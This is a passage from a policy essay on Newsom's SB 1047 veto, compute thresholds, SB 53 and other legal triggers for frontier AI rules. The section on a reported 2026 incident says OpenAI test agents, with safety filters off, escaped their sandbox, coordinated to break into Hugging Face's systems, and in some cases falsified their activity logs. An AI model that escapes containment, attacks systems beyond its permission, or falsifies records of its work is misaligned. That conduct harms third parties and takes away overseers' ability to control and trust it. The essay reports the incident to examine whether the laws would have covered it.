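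At the end of 2025, neither Colorado's law nor the EU's high-risk duties had taken effect. Colorado had postponed its law from February to June 2026, and the European Commission had proposed moving the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. SB 1047 might well have been delayed too, but these postponements show that regulating uses also requires difficult rules. Someone has to define every risky use and write standards for each that a hospital, a bank and an employer can all follow.

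### Paperwork for harmless uses

Use-based rules can also burden the simple functions that Newsom wanted to protect. A business has to identify and classify each use before it can show that the use is harmless. The shoe retailer might use the same model to answer customers, translate product pages, predict demand and sort job applications. Only the last would be high-risk under the EU's list, but the retailer would have to examine all four to know that. SB 1047 would have covered all four through a single set of duties on the model's developer.

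Dean Ball warned about California's requirement that state contractors document all their uses of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Mowshowitz quotes him on thezvi as fearing that Western policymakers were "sleepwalking" toward such rules for the whole economy. As described, the rules would require an office cleaning firm that used a chatbot to draft emails to record that use alongside any that might affect someone's safety.

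Ball's warning is notable because he did not share Mowshowitz's general view of the veto. Mowshowitz says Ball was the only person he had found who thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere. He also describes Ball as even more apprehensive about use-based rules than he is himself. Mowshowitz predicts that such rules will bring a growing list of vague and sometimes absolute demands, whereas SB 1047 required reasonable care.

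The contractor rule is an imperfect example of what Newsom proposed in the veto message. It covers all uses, whereas Newsom wanted the law to distinguish critical decisions and sensitive data from the rest. It also applies only to companies that choose to sell to the state. The EU's light duties for ordinary chatbots show that lawmakers can leave most simple functions nearly alone. Businesses that deploy AI would still have to sort their uses, which is little work for one chatbot but grows with every new use. SB 1047 would have put much heavier duties on developers, but only a few companies would have had them, and the duties would not have multiplied with each customer.

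### The break-in at Hugging Face

A use-based law assumes that regulators can recognize dangerous uses in advance. An incident in July 2026 tested that assumption. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack when working as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment.

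The OpenAI models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

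OpenAI said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of METR's findings. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

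Newsom's three tests of deployment context would probably not have applied. No one had deployed these agents in a hospital or a power plant, or used them to help decide who got a loan. OpenAI had not given them sensitive data, although they later used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. From the outside, OpenAI was testing its own product in a closed environment, which most people would call safer than selling it.

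Colorado's test of consequential decisions would not have covered the evaluation either. The EU's high-risk list would not have applied, because the EU AI Act exempts AI used solely for research, as Chun and colleagues note. The Act's duties for very large general-purpose models were the most likely to apply, at least to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI sold it in the EU and its training exceeded 10^25 operations. It is less clear whether they applied to the unreleased model, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

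A legislature could sensibly add "testing an AI model's ability to hack" to a list of high-risk uses. But this would be a rule for developers of highly capable models, and lawmakers would again need a capability test, or a proxy such as training compute, to decide which models were capable enough to require it.

Newsom's broader premise is stronger than his three tests, because context did affect the danger. The same models might never have reached Hugging Face if their filters had been on or their environment had been more secure. Closer monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, since OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. But a law that considered only deployment would have missed this context, which existed inside the developer's own systems before any deployer or customer was involved.

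Other laws can still apply after such an event. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These measures may deter carelessness or compensate a victim, but they do not require a developer to have its test environment audited beforehand.

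### Why SB 53 did not reach it

Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in 2025, and it had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office decided that the attack was not reportable, and people have since given different reasons why.

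Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow was probably referring to the attack's severity rather than to training compute, because the spokesperson's explanation concerns the kind of incident.

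OpenAI pointed to a different gap in August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request implies that the law did not apply because the agents were still in testing. KQED gave both explanations, reporting that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

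According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, by contrast, blamed the threshold of 10^26 operations but acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. He therefore had to rely on someone else's information about OpenAI's models for this point.

These explanations can all be true, because an incident is reportable only if it meets several conditions. It has to involve a model above 10^26 operations and be one of the kinds of incident that the law lists. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, describes these kinds as certain deadly harms, loss of control, and deceptive techniques outside testing.

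The requirement of actual harm seems enough by itself to exclude the Hugging Face attack. Amendments during the bill's passage narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone, and no one has reported that the attack did. The law's broader category of catastrophic risk concerns more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly. The same attack would have met neither standard even if OpenAI had used 10^27 operations to train the agents.

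The exclusion for testing is less clear-cut than press accounts suggest. It is part of the deception category and covers evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behavior, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Since some agents falsified their logs, a lawyer could argue that they deceived their developer outside the kind of test the law excludes. The lawyer would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

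McCandlish could still be right that the models fell below 10^26 operations, since OpenAI has not published their training compute. If he is right, the incident is the best example so far of the complaint that size thresholds miss dangerous small models, because a threshold would have exempted models that attacked another company. If the models were larger, the incident shows the harm in waiting for someone to get hurt before requiring a report, but it isn't evidence about size thresholds.

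### Would SB 1047 have reached it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill offered several ways to trigger its requirements. Whether he is right depends first on the models' size. The bill's original thresholds would still have applied in July 2026, and without figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether either model exceeded both.

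The two laws differ in several other ways that matter here.

| | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| When loss of control is reportable | If it kills or injures someone | If it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm |
| Incidents during testing | Excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it | No exclusion from reporting |
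| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | None | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | 10 percent of computing cost for a first harmful violation |

If the models were covered, much of SB 1047 would have applied while OpenAI was still testing them. The bill required a developer to have security protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training began, and to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The exemption for "reasonable evaluation" removed only the checks required before use or release. The bill did not define that term, so a hacking test with the filters off and a leaky environment might not have qualified.

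OpenAI would probably have reported the incident to the attorney general. The bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The agents' conduct resembles both. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a disastrous cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure under the bill. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The state could have answered that hundreds of agents loose on the internet, with their safety filters off, increased the risk while the attack lasted.

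It is harder to judge whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to guard against loss of control. An audit might have caught weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but it might also have missed them, since an auditor would have visited once a year and checked the company against a plan it had written itself.

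The audit would have helped more after the incident. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the incident, but only for 18 days. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, the auditor could have demanded unredacted documents and would have had to assess the company's internal controls.

SB 1047 would also have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that led to theft or harm, if the model cost $200 million in computing. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. Either amount would be fairly small for a company of OpenAI's size.

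Newsom's office did not address whether the vetoed bill would have worked better. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Pho that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it was designed to be updated as threats changed. Two members of Congress who had urged the veto, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it. Khanna thought the federal government should regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

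SB 1047 would therefore have been more likely to apply to the agents than either a use-based law or SB 53, because its duties covered training and testing and its definition of an incident was broader. Its size thresholds could only have reduced that likelihood.

### Harms that depend on the setting

Most decisions made with AI are unlike the Hugging Face attack, and Newsom's premise is right for many of them. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 answers, or about 100 times in 100,000 answers. In the shoe shop, 100 customers get the wrong delivery date. In a hospital that uses the same model to suggest drug doses, 100 patients are at risk. If a pharmacist checks every suggestion and catches 90 percent of the errors, 10 patients are at risk. The model is the same in all three cases, so a regulator who knew only its training compute could not tell them apart.

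Lee's case for placing duties on deployers fits this example because a developer can lower the error rate, but only the hospital can decide whether a pharmacist checks the dose.

SB 1047 would have done little about dosing errors, even when a covered model made them. A wrong dose that killed three patients would not have been a critical harm, because the bill required mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million of damage. The same error repeated in thousands of hospitals might have qualified if the model acted with little human oversight and a person who did the same would have committed a crime involving at least gross negligence. It would have been even less likely to qualify if a pharmacist approved every dose.

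Hiring is further from the bill's subject. A program that wrongly rejects older applicants can harm thousands of people, one at a time, without killing anyone or doing anything that is a crime under the Penal Code. It can also be very small, perhaps a scoring formula trained in minutes on an employer's past decisions. Without its size thresholds, SB 1047 would have covered the program's developer, but none of the bill's safety duties would have concerned the rejected applicants.

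## Whether the two complaints contradict each other

Each of Newsom's complaints has some support on its own. Capable models have appeared below SB 1047's size thresholds, and the bill applied the same duties to large models regardless of how customers used them. But critics of the veto asked how the bill could be both too weak, because it left out small models, and too strict with large ones, and how having no bill could solve either problem.

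### The critics' charge

Mowshowitz collected the criticism on thezvi and added his own. He read Newsom as claiming to veto the bill because it did not go far enough, and he did not believe that claim. He thought Newsom would have been less likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold or none.

Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* reported that Newsom had also said in a statement that the bill fell short of a flexible, comprehensive solution. Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed this was the real reason for the veto, and predicted that Newsom would veto a more comprehensive bill too. Michael Cohen pointed out that the governor could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill should go further.

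Miles Brundage and Samuel Hammond made different points. Brundage found it odd that Newsom treated the exemption for small models as a flaw, and thought California's Democrats were making little effort to show a principle behind the veto. Hammond accepted Newsom's stated reason as sincere but objected to the policy, because he thought a law should focus on the riskiest models.

Brundage's remark about Democrats referred to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Newsom, however, had just warned that small models might be as dangerous as large ones. Their reasons for supporting the veto are hard to reconcile, but Pelosi spoke only for herself, so her statement cannot show that Newsom contradicted himself.

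Fortune (2024) reported that on 17 September 2024, at a Salesforce conference, Newsom worried aloud about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". According to Mowshowitz, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent that day. Mowshowitz summarized Newsom's remark as concern for the "little guy", and thought it absurd that Newsom then vetoed the bill for leaving the little guy out.

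Newsom's own words are easier to reconcile with the veto than that summary is. He may have worried that large developers would stop publishing models that others build on, a concern Calvin took seriously. Someone can share that concern and also believe small models may be dangerous.

If California answered the small-model complaint by putting safety duties on small developers, many of those developers would belong to the open-source community that Newsom wanted to protect. That remedy would conflict with his concern for the community more than his two complaints conflict with each other.

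The critics' charge could mean that the two complaints cannot both be true. It could also mean that they require opposite amendments, so no legislature could satisfy both, or that nobody who held both would prefer no bill to SB 1047.

### Can both complaints be true?

The two complaints do not contradict each other, because a bill can miss some dangerous models and still burden harmless uses of the models it covers.

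The two complaints sound inconsistent because people often speak of a law's breadth as if it were a single quantity. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* reports in its first sentence that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad". The title and the sentence each fairly summarize part of his message.

Legal theorists regard this combination as normal. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that serves some purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs because dogs often annoy customers. The ban keeps out a quiet guide dog but does nothing about a screaming child. It is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive because being a dog only roughly coincides with being a nuisance. Schauer argues that having rules means accepting such errors. If the staff ignored the ban whenever a dog seemed harmless,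 they would be judging case by case rather than following a rule.

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner explain in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) why lawmakers accept such errors. They compare precise rules, such as a numerical speed limit, with broad standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a precise rule will wrongly prohibit some conduct and wrongly allow other conduct. A standard can fit each case better, but it costs more to apply and leaves people less certain of what the law requires.

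SB 1047 used a precise rule to determine which developers it covered and a standard, reasonable care, to govern much of what they had to do. When Newsom asked the state to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of cost and compute, he was in effect asking for a standard to determine coverage too.

The same threshold can deserve both complaints. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A size threshold covers 8 models, and 5 of those are dangerous. The law then misses 5 dangerous models and needlessly burdens 3 harmless ones.

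The two complaints are compatible if size is only a rough guide to danger, which even SB 1047's defenders accepted. They would conflict only if every model above a certain size were dangerous and every model below it harmless. A threshold set too high would then miss dangerous models, and one set too low would cover harmless models, but no threshold could do both.

The two complaints do not contradict each other. In June 2024, three months before the veto, a California State Assembly committee anticipated that a compute threshold could err in both directions. Its analysis, which strongly favored the bill, said that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm. It also said that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense within five years. The committee proposed updating the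 threshold yearly to deal with either outcome.

### Do the complaints call for opposite amendments?

The next table extends the example by changing the rule. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Lower threshold | 30 | 2 | 22 |
| Higher threshold | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Better proxy | 9 | 2 | 1 |

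A lower threshold covers every model the original did and usually more, so it cannot increase the number of dangerous models missed or reduce the number of harmless ones burdened. Raising the threshold has the reverse effect. The critics therefore have a point if a legislature can change only the number, because reducing one error tends to worsen the other.

A better proxy can reduce both errors because it changes which models are covered. For example, a reliable test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might cover a small dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one. In the table, such a test covers three more dangerous models than the original threshold and two fewer harmless ones, so it covers one more model overall.

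But this example counts only models. Newsom's small-model complaint is about dangerous *models* that the bill misses, while his basic-functions complaint is about harmless *uses* of models that it covers. Suppose each model has 1,000 uses, 990 of them trivial. The 8 models the bill covers then have 7,920 trivial uses between them, although only 3 of those models are harmless. Even a perfect test, which covered all 10 dangerous models and no others, would cover models with 9,900 trivial uses.

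This difference helps Newsom answer the charge of contradiction. Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy for the basic-functions complaint, because it would exempt a large model's dangerous uses along with its trivial ones. A better remedy would keep the threshold and relax the duties for harmless uses. A legislature could do that and also extend the law to dangerous small models.

The same difference weakens his case against SB 1047. Even a perfectly accurate test for dangerous models could not satisfy someone who objects whenever a covered model is used for something trivial. Counting uses also exaggerates the burden, because most of the bill's duties did not increase with the number of customers a developer had.

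Regulating models by how they are used would answer both complaints only when a small model is dangerous because of where it is deployed, as with the power-grid model. It might miss the drug-design software that Urbina and colleagues adapted to propose nerve agents, because that software's output didn't affect a patient, a loan or a power plant.

### An early draft that addressed both

An earlier version of SB 1047 contained a provision aimed at each kind of error. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, covered any model that met either of two definitions. The first required training with more than 10^26 operations. The second, the similar-performance clause, applied to a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks of general performance,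 a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

As training methods improved, the clause would have covered smaller models each year. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would have covered models with computing costs under $4 million after two years. The clause set no fixed minimum for compute, but compute still mattered because a developer had to judge what a given amount was likely to produce.

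The draft also had a "limited duty exemption" for harmless models above the threshold. A developer could claim it by reasonably excluding the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, which meant the ability to help someone cause one of the disasters the bill listed. One way to do this was to show that the model would perform worse than either an uncovered model that plainly lacked such abilities or a model that was already exempt. An exempt model's developer would not have had to write a safety protocol or certify compliance every year.

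Together, these provisions would have addressed much, but not all, of Newsom's later criticism. The similar-performance clause relied on general benchmarks, so it would probably have missed specialized models such as Evo 2, which works on DNA. The exemption depended on what a model could do, so the developer of a model with a hazardous capability would have kept its full duties even if customers used the model only to track parcels.

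Still, the draft shows that a legislature can widen a law for small models and narrow it for large ones in the same bill, so the two complaints do not require opposite amendments.

### How the definition changed

Legislators had removed both provisions before the bill reached Newsom.

| Version in 2024 | Covered models | Exemption for harmless large models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Above 10^26 operations, *or* similar performance | Yes |
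| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations *and* $100 million | Yes |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Same, with compute adjustable from 2027 | No |
| Enrolled text, August | Same, with a $10 million minimum for new fine-tuned models | No |

Industry groups had attacked both provisions since the spring. On 26 March, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about an earlier draft. It complained that the similar-performance clause gave developers little certainty about which models it covered, and predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. In the same paragraph, it called the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because small models could pose much greater risks than large ones.

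Newsom made a similar pair of complaints six months later. The coalition had sent a copy of the letter to his legislative affairs office, so his office had the argument long before the veto, but this does not show that he took it from industry.

The coalition also called the exemption, which then had a different name, a catch-22. It argued that a developer would have to test a model to rule out a hazardous capability but could not train the model until it had done so. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied in its analysis that this misread the bill, because a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model if it first put the required protections in place.

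Wiener announced the $100 million test at a town hall shortly before the June amendment. According to Transformer, he said he was not looking to cover startups or people making smaller models. The California Legislature's text of 5 June added the test and deleted the similar-performance clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that Wiener removed the clause because critics feared it would gradually cover smaller models.

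In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz was dismayed by the change and blamed it on industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill. He argued that the old definition would have grown stricter over time, whereas the new one would weaken as computing became cheaper. But he hoped the change would make little practical difference, because a developer that spent only $100 million in 2026 would be behind others that had spent more, and so could probably have claimed the exemption anyway.

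The exemption lasted less than two more weeks. On 18 June, the California State Assembly committee proposed removing it and quoted the coalition's catch-22 argument. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some advanced models completely, because SB 1047 rested on the idea that advanced models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky. Mowshowitz later blamed opponents for forcing the exemption out, but the committee's analysis suggests that supporters of strict rules also had reasons to drop it.

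The last amendments came in August, and Anthropic proposed many of them, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. A commentary published by Brookings argued that misrepresentations of the bill had influenced them, and urged Newsom to base his decision on the actual text.

### Did Newsom fault a gap that opponents had sought?

Wiener narrowed the bill after critics objected that it might cover smaller models, and Newsom then vetoed it partly because it did not cover them.

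Industry made the same argument before Newsom did. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to vote against the bill, partly on the grounds that developers of cheaper and more efficient models could continue "unchecked". Eleven weeks earlier, the Legislature had deleted the clause that would have regulated some of them.

The chamber's position was more consistent than this sequence suggests. In March, when the clause was still in the bill, it had already called the bill too narrow and argued that models with *lower performance*, as well as smaller ones, could be more dangerous. Someone who distrusts both compute and benchmark scores as measures of danger can object to a rule based on either. The chamber wanted California to regulate high-risk applications of AI instead of the technology itself, so it was not seeking a better definition of a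 covered model.

Newsom's responsibility for the gap is less clear. Published accounts attribute the June change to Wiener and his industry critics. Transformer reported that Newsom avoided questions about the bill in the week of the town hall, saying only that he worried about over-regulation but took developers' warnings seriously. He could have asked the Legislature during the summer to restore the clause. But that would have answered only part of his warning about "smaller, specialized models", because the bill would have covered cheap general-purpose models again but still left out most specialized ones.

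### Could someone who held both complaints prefer no bill?

The example of the 100 models can also test the claim that no one who held both complaints would choose to have no law. Let *v* be the yearly benefit of putting safety duties on a dangerous model, and *c* the yearly cost of putting them on a harmless one. Compared with no law, the original threshold is worth:

5*v* − 3*c*

This sum excludes the 5 dangerous models that the law misses, because they would also be missed if there were no law. The critics are therefore right that the small-model complaint alone gives no reason to veto the bill.

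A person who held both complaints could still prefer no law if *c* were more than five-thirds of *v*. That person would have to think the duties were expensive for harmless models or did little to make dangerous ones safer. Either way, the decision would depend on the law's burdens and benefits for large models, not on its failure to cover small ones.

Newsom's warning about a false sense of security could change that. If *f* is the extra harm from officials watching small models less carefully, the law would be worth 5*v* − 3*c* − *f*. A large enough *f* would make the small-model complaint a reason for a veto, but Newsom offered no evidence that *f* was that large.

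The chance of a better law could also justify a veto. Suppose *v* is 3 and *c* is 1, and leave out false security. The original threshold is worth 12 a year, and the better proxy, which covers 8 dangerous models and 1 harmless one, is worth 23. Over five years, signing the bill and never amending it would be worth 60, while vetoing it and passing the better law a year later would be worth 92. The veto would therefore be better if the chance of passing that law were above about 65 percent.

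That calculation assumes that signing the bill would prevent the better law from passing. If the Legislature were as likely to replace SB 1047 after a year as to pass the better law from scratch, signing would always be the better choice, because California would have some protection in the meantime. The case for a veto therefore depends on a flawed law making a good one harder to pass. Legislators might consider the problem solved, for instance, or companies might resist changing systems they had just built to comply. Calvin had argued the opposite, that political support grows with use.

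Someone who held both complaints could reasonably like a bill with a lower threshold less than the original, so Mowshowitz's question about whether Newsom would have signed one does not settle the matter. In the example, the lower threshold covers 3 more dangerous models but burdens 19 more harmless ones. At the same values of *v* and *c*, it is worth 2 a year, compared with 12 for the original threshold. A better question is whether Newsom would have signed a bill that reduced both errors, which the Legislature never sent him in 2024.

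### Did Newsom mean it?

Newsom's argument could be valid even if he vetoed the bill for other reasons. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambitions, and Piper blamed lobbyists. Newsom spoke openly about the industry at the Salesforce conference, where he said that he wanted to maintain California's dominance and innovation but felt a responsibility to address "more extreme concerns", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The best evidence that the small-model complaint did not decide the veto came a year later, when he signed SB 53. That bill excluded models below the compute threshold, a change that a later California State Assembly analysis lists among those made "to address opposition concerns". It also dropped the requirement for independent audits.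 Newsom thus accepted the gap for small models in a law that placed lighter requirements on large developers. But Dean Ball turned out to be right that Newsom was at least sincere about wanting to regulate AI more in future.

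## Legal triggers that try to answer both complaints

Since the veto, governments and AI companies have proposed several triggers besides SB 1047's size thresholds. A trigger is the condition that decides whether a law applies to a model or its developer. Most of the proposals concern "frontier models", the few highly capable general-purpose models that could pose unusually serious risks. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, describes a problem much like Newsom's two complaints, in which a broad definition of these models burdens relatively benign ones and a narrow definition misses dangerous ones.

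### What Newsom's experts said about thresholds

Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, whom Newsom named on the day of the veto, led the group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill but compared four kinds of threshold a law could use.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | Main problem for AI |
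|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | Employers with ten or fewer workers need not keep some injury records | Misses small companies with influential models, and catches large ones that are only exploring AI |
| The cost of the model, in computing or money | Chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Predicts risk poorly and goes out of date quickly |
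| The model's test results | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Experts have not agreed which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users or the decisions it affects | Very large online platforms face extra duties in the EU | Developers may not know who uses a model, or how |

The experts recommend choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose. A legislature could protect startups by exempting companies with few staff or little revenue, and it could try to prevent misuse by basing the rules on how models perform on tests of dangerous abilities. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, so by this reasoning test results would have suited its main purpose better than training cost did.

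But the measure that fits best may be hard to use. Test results and effects on the public come too late for some precautions, as Heim and Koessler also pointed out. People must also agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders need a way to check it. The experts cite New York's experience with an earlier AI law to warn that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

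Training compute does fairly well on these practical points, but the experts advise against using it alone. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Training compute also doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. The first two criticisms support Newsom's complaint about small models, and the third supports his wish to consider deployment context. If lawmakers use compute at all, the experts would make it an easily applied first filter, as Heim and Koessler would.

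The group also wants lawmakers to be able to update the threshold and replace the metric it uses. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only the Legislature could have replaced compute with another metric.

The group received more than 60 responses to a draft. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the experts to dismiss them more firmly. Everyone who discussed the thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws.

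### A lower compute threshold

One way to answer the small-model complaint is to keep a compute threshold but lower it. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a leading developer's model that fell just short of 10^26, as well as Llama 3.1 405B. It would miss DeepSeek-V3, which used about a third of 10^25 operations, and the DNA model Evo 2, which used less than a quarter. Covering Evo 2 would require a threshold of about 2 × 10^24 operations. A training run of that size costs less than $3 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the law would apply to many small developers.

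The lower number would also go out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations needs less than 10^25 after about 15 months. At the slower 1.9-fold rate, the same drop takes about three and a half years.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. On 30 November he argued that its threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the compute used by leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the threshold.

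Sacks's worry about startups is harder to dismiss, because a well-funded startup can afford a run of 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $14 million, and it will cost less as chips improve.

### Compute plus company revenue

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but has no training-cost test. The total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 3 × 10^25 in later fine-tuning would therefore exceed the threshold.

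A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it is also a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act has moved in the same direction. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes an earlier version with thresholds of 10^26 operations and about $100 million in training cost, which also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The amended act instead pairs compute with company revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

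Revenue is a better guide than training cost to whether a company can afford to comply. Pairing it with compute also avoids one fault that Newsom's experts found in company-based measures, because a supermarket chain with high revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But adding a revenue condition doesn't address the complaint about small models, because a law that requires both conditions can't cover any model that a compute threshold alone would miss.

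The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law misses models such as DeepSeek's, which are easily jailbroken. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds need updating. The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation, which would probably have been faster.

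According to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*, some critics also worry that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 percent and avoid the law with almost no loss of performance.

SB 53 does more to address the basic-functions complaint, but through its duties rather than its trigger. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 left out SB 1047's annual audits and full shutdown requirement. A very large model that answers shoppers' questions is still covered, but its developer has less to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Lighter duties reduce the burden of covering a harmless model by mistake, but they also offer less protection when the model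 is dangerous.

### Compute plus other criteria

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations but also lets regulators consider other criteria for systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, energy use, test results and the model's reach in the EU market, for example through at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to a model that may pose systemic risk despite being below the numerical thresholds.

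A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, so the Act allows regulators to correct errors in both directions. They could use test results to bring a model like DeepSeek-V3 under the stricter duties, and could exempt a very large model if it proved harmless. SB 1047's April 2024 draft was meant to do much the same through its similar-performance clause and its exemption.

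The EU's approach needs regulators who notice the right models and can judge them. It also leaves small developers less certain of their legal position, which was the trade associations' objection to the similar-performance clause. Several of the criteria measure size or popularity instead of danger. If 10,000 retailers used a model only to answer customers, it would meet the test for reach even if it were harmless. The rules concern general-purpose models, so they probably do not apply to a specialized model like Evo 2.

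### Tested capabilities

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice plan a biological attack. Such a trigger comes as close as any can to the "actual risks" in Newsom's veto message, at least for harms that depend mainly on what a model can do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a system for the United States. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards each level requires. The proposal follows the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, but the paper acknowledges that there is currently no comparable way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous.

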